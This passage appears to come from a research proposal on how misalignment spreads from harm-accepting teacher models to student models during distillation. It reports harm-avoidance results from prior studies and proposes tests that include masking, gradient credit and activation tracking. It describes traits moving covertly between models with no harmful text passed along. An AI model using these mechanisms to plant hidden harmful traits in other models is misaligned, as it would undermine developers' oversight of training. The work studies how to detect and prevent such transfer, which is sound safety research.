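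If misalignment didn't spread, the result would be ambiguous, because one score for a whole answer might be too noisy for the model to learn anything from in 1,200 rollouts. Researchers could check this by rewarding a harmless habit that also appears in 5% of answers, such as ending with a question. If the habit spreads but misalignment doesn't, noise isn't the reason misalignment failed to spread.

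An even easier experiment would randomly shuffle the token advantages within each answer during training. This preserves the answer's total but breaks the link between each token and its score. If misalignment is passed on through reinforcement of whole answers, some of it should survive the shuffling. If it is passed on through a shift in shared weights, most of it should disappear, because that shift depends on which token received which score. Most of it should also disappear if training reinforces single harmful words, so this test can't distinguish that version of the reinforcement explanation from a broader shift.

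### Masking the strongest disagreements

If a few harmless tokens cause most of the shift, masking them (setting their advantages to zero) should prevent much of the transfer. Tang and Yen (2026) ran a similar off-policy experiment in *Imprinting*. They used 22 short scenarios to make two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing and one less willing to accept harm to people. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and students trained only on the correct answers. Tang and Yen then used the ManagerBench benchmark to measure harm avoidance, the share of scenarios in which the student gives up some of its objective to avoid a risk of harm.

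Tang and Yen excluded from the loss the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers' most likely next tokens differed. For comparison, they excluded the same number of random positions.

| Student and excluded positions | Harm avoidance, harm-avoiding teacher (%) | Harm avoidance, harm-accepting teacher (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 58.1 | 31.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, teachers differ | 51.3 | 31.7 | 19.6 |
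| Granite-4.1-8B, random | 53.6 | 27.5 | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, teachers differ | 46.3 | 36.8 | 9.5 |

Masking these few tokens shrank the gap between students by 28% for Qwen and 64% for Granite, so the tokens have a disproportionately large effect. But for Qwen, almost the entire change came from the student of the harm-avoiding teacher. Masking did almost nothing to reduce the harmful trait in the student of the harm-accepting teacher, which stayed at about 31%, well below the 45.6% of a student whose teacher was the original Qwen3-32B.

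In an on-policy version, researchers would mask the tokens with the largest advantages. Some of these may be harmful words, so masking all of them would reduce transfer under both explanations. The experiment should therefore mask large-advantage tokens only in harmless passages for some students and only in harmful passages for others, with the same number masked for each student. If masking in harmless passages reduces transfer more, that favours a broader shift towards the teacher.

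Large disagreements between teacher and student are often about style, which weakens the test. Armandpour and colleagues describe a teacher that prefers "four" where the student writes "4". They found that the size of the disagreement hardly predicted whether the teacher's guidance would help the student reach a correct answer, with correlations below 0.05. If the same holds for misalignment, the mask would remove many irrelevant tokens and miss some important ones.

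### Teachers from another model family

A teacher from another family doesn't share the student's starting weights, so the theorem on subliminal learning doesn't apply. The two models also need compatible tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) or a method for translating scores between them. Tang and colleagues, for example, computed the loss only over tokens that have the same number in both models.

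Tang and Yen have run part of this experiment with misaligned behaviour. Two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.1-8B, answered 6,943 knowledge questions, and Qwen3-32B teachers scored their answers. The table shows each student's harm avoidance after training.

| Student | With the original Qwen3-32B as teacher (%) | With the harm-accepting teacher (%) | With the harm-avoiding teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
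| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.5 | 28.4 | 35.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 39.5 | 33.4 | 42.5 |

The harm-accepting teacher lowered the students' harm avoidance by 7.1 and 6.1 points compared with the original model, although the students never saw its text and their weights had a different origin from the teacher's. The students probably sampled few harm-accepting answers, because knowledge questions rarely give them a chance to accept harm to people. The drop therefore counts against a simple reinforcement account, and it suggests that a shift doesn't need a shared starting point, at least for an effect of this size. The gaps between students of the two altered teachers were 7.4 and 9.1 points, about a third of the gaps in the runs on teacher-written answers.

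The existing experiments lack a comparison with a teacher that shares the student's starting weights. This comparison would be most useful combined with a filter. If shared weights cause the transfer, filtering should make little difference when the teacher shares the student's starting weights, and little transfer should remain when it doesn't. If reinforcement causes it, filtering should slow the transfer with both teachers.

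A foreign teacher also disagrees with the student about style on almost every line, and this could drown out the rest. Baumann and colleagues found a way to cancel such differences in mathematics. They used one teacher that had seen a correct solution and one that had seen an incorrect solution, and subtracted the scores of the second from those of the first. For misalignment, the two teachers could be foreign models that had learned from bad and from good answers to the same prompts:

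$$A_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \pi_{\text{bad}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{good}}(y_t)\big]$$

This formula no longer includes the student's own probability, so the push doesn't weaken as the student approaches the bad teacher, and the student could overshoot. Researchers should therefore use the formula only to compare the early part of training.

### Movement along a misalignment direction

The shift account implies that something inside the student changes before its answers do. To look for that change, researchers could record the average activations of the misaligned teacher and of a harmless sibling on neutral prompts, and call the difference $v$. If $h_k$ is the student's average activation after $k$ updates, its progress along $v$ is

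$$m_k = \frac{(h_k - h_0)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

This quantity is 0 at the start and 1 when the student has moved by the full difference between the two teachers. $v$ should come from teachers other than the student's own, so that the measurement doesn't just pick up one teacher's style. For example, if the student's teacher gives bad medical advice, $v$ could come from the finance and sports teachers. Random directions of the same length as $v$ would give a baseline.

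The shift account predicts that $m_k$ rises before the student samples any misaligned answers. At a starting rate of 5%, there is almost no time to observe this, because the first misaligned answer arrives on average in the third update, and Askin and colleagues' learning rate was still warming up until the fifth. At a starting rate of 0.1%, the average wait is 125 updates. The test therefore needs a low starting rate, achieved with either prompts that leave little room for harm or a strict filter.

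A similar measurement exists for students trained on a teacher's number sequences. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* tracked students along a fixed direction, computed from how much more likely certain texts become when a model is instructed to show the trait. Keeping students close to their starting position along this direction reduced malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%.

Blocking movement along this direction would probably also reduce misalignment in on-policy distillation, but that wouldn't show which explanation is right. If the direction underlies harmful answers, blocking it should help whatever pushed the student along it. Only the timing of the student's movement can distinguish the two explanations.

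### Tracing the effect to individual rollouts

Gradients can show which rollouts make the student worse. Let $M$ be the student's average log-probability of the harmful answers in a fixed test set minus that of the safe ones. Its gradient $\nabla M$ points towards weights that make harmful answers likelier. The credit of a rollout $y$ is then

$$c(y) = \eta\,\nabla M^\top P \sum_t A_t\,\nabla\log\pi_s(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

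where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $P$ is the optimiser's scaling of each weight. Adding up the credits of all aligned rollouts and of all misaligned ones divides the predicted rise in $M$ between them. If reinforcement is at work, most of the credit should go to misaligned rollouts. On the shift account, most should go to aligned ones, simply because there are so many of them.

The credits are reliable only in large groups. In its number-sequence experiments, *Trait-Direction Drift* scored each training sample by how much more likely the trait instruction made it. The correlation between this score and the sample's measured effect on the student after one update was only 0.05 to 0.27. When the paper grouped samples by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between score and the student's total movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Researchers should also check that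 the credits add up to the measured change in $M$.

Armandpour and colleagues' method can isolate the direct effect at single tokens. At points where an answer could branch, they sampled many completions after each possible next token and counted how many ended in a correct answer. They used these counts to work out the ideal update at each point, then compared it with the update from distillation. With Qwen3-0.6B on yes-or-no reading questions, the cosine similarity between the two updates averaged 0.044 in incorrect answers and 0.011 in correct ones.

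Counting misaligned endings instead would measure how strongly the teacher's scores favour words that lead the student towards them. This is reinforcement in the narrow sense, which excludes any effect on other text. The credits $c(y)$ include both narrow reinforcement and effects on other text, so a large credit for rollouts where the teacher doesn't favour such words would suggest that the credit comes from shared weights. The method needs 45,000 to 200,000 extra rollouts per question, so it would be practical only for a few dozen prompts.

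To test causation, researchers could remove the component of each update that points along $\nabla M$, as Kitkana and Arora did with digit classifiers. Removing it only from the updates on aligned rollouts should prevent most of the transfer if the broader shift explains it, but almost none if reinforcement does.

### The predictions side by side

| Experiment | Reinforcement | Shift | Loss of caution |
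|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned rollouts only, centred scores | Much slower rise | Almost the same rise | Almost the same rise |
| Misaligned rollouts only, equal numbers | Much faster rise | Somewhat faster rise | Slower rise, as they contain few warnings |
| More misaligned rollouts per batch | Steep increase | Slight increase | Slight decrease |
| Positive scores only | Most of the transfer | Some transfer | Little transfer |
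| Negative scores only | Little transfer | Some transfer | Most of the transfer |
| Judge's reward instead of token scores | Same rise, given enough rollouts | Little or no rise | Little or no rise |
| Masking large scores in harmless passages | Little change | Large reduction | Large reduction if the mask covers warnings |
| Teacher from another family, with a filter | Slow transfer | Little, if shared weights are needed | Transfer, if the teacher also avoids warnings |
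| Activations before the first misaligned rollout | Little movement | Clear movement | Movement as warnings disappear |
| Gradient credit | Mostly misaligned rollouts | Mostly aligned rollouts | Mostly rollouts with warnings |

Mixed results are likely. For instance, under the mixed account in which reinforced answers generalise, we would expect the results in the reinforcement column, but also misalignment on topics that the misaligned rollouts never covered.

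### Controls, judges and seeds

Every experiment needs control students trained by a harmless teacher, because training itself can make a model less safe, as Dang and colleagues found with their reversible teacher. The two control teachers proposed for the mathematics runs, one trained on good answers and one on something neutral, would also work here.

Tang and colleagues also varied how many of the teacher's documents stated the preference. Transfer fell steadily as that number fell, and was negligible at zero. A similar experiment could mix different proportions of good answers into a misaligned teacher's training data. If transfer didn't fall as the proportion of good answers rose, that would suggest it was a side effect of training.

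The learning rate can distort comparisons between groups. When Piskorz and colleagues raised it fivefold, scores on unrelated benchmarks fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, compared with at most 1.3 points at the lower rate. Accuracy with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%, depending partly on the learning rate. Filters and masks change the size of the gradients, so each group should be tested over its own range of learning rates.

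One judge should select the rollouts and a different one should score the final test. In Askin and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash did both, so any kind of harm it overlooks would pass the filter and also be missed in the final test. People should also read a sample of the rollouts that pass. If they find no misaligned answers among 400, the true share is probably below 0.75%, which still allows seven or eight among 1,000 rollouts. They would have to read 3,000 and find none to lower that limit to 0.1%.

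The number of training seeds needed depends on how much students differ by chance. An experiment with $n$ matched pairs of students, and differences within pairs that have a standard deviation of $s$, has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about $2.8\,s/\sqrt{n}$. The three filtering comparisons suggest that $s$ is about 2.5 points, if each averages over 12 students. An experiment with 12 teachers could then detect a difference of about 2 points with one seed per teacher, or about 1.2 points with three. These figures are rough because the estimate of $s$ rests on only three comparisons.

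In Dang and colleagues' study, students' rates ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. If students varied that much in these experiments, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups would take about 100 seeds per group, so a small pilot should come first.

Using 12 teachers in each of four groups, with three seeds per teacher, takes 144 runs. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned each misaligned model in 20 to 75 minutes on a single GPU. On-policy runs probably take longer because the student also has to generate answers, but the experiment is still modest.

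The statistical test should treat each trained student as one observation. Tang and Yen compared pairs of students on the same scenarios with McNemar's test, which counts the scenarios where only one of the two avoids harm. The test is sensitive to differences between two particular students, but it doesn't show whether new seeds would give the same result. Tang and colleagues instead counted how many students exceeded every matched control, then shuffled the labels 20,000 times to see how often chance would produce as many. For Pythia models with different initial weights and data order, 5,010 students exceeded every control, while only 5% of shuffles gave more than 586.

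Researchers should claim that filtering makes no difference only if the whole confidence interval for its effect lies within a limit set in advance, such as 3 points.

### Which experiments to run first

Several of these experiments have been partly done. Askin and colleagues trained students only on aligned rollouts, but did not centre the scores or take measurements within the first epoch. Piskorz and colleagues tested a trait with a starting rate near zero, and Tang and Yen tried teachers from another family. Masking and activation tracking have precedents only in training on teacher-written text, and the clearest test of gradients used a digit classifier. Nobody seems to have tested the split by sign or the judge's reward with misaligned teachers.

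The four-group experiment with centred scores would do the most to tell the two explanations apart, because they predict speeds that differ several-fold. It also extends an existing run. Varying the share of misaligned rollouts should come next, because it needs the same software and a mixture of the two processes would produce a line with an intermediate slope.

After that, splitting the scores by sign and protecting warnings would test the loss of caution, which the first two experiments can't distinguish from a broader shift. Using the judge's reward is the best way to test whether reinforcement alone would be enough to pass on misalignment, but only a positive result would be easy to interpret.

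Gradient credits rank in the middle. They could be calculated during the runs above with a moderate amount of compute, but they depend on approximations that only retraining can check. Masking ranks lower because large scores reflect both style and substance.

Distilling from an unrelated teacher would mainly test whether shared weights are necessary, but a broader shift towards the teacher could happen without them. Tracking activations would help least in telling the two explanations apart, because an early movement along $v$ could accompany the transfer without causing it.
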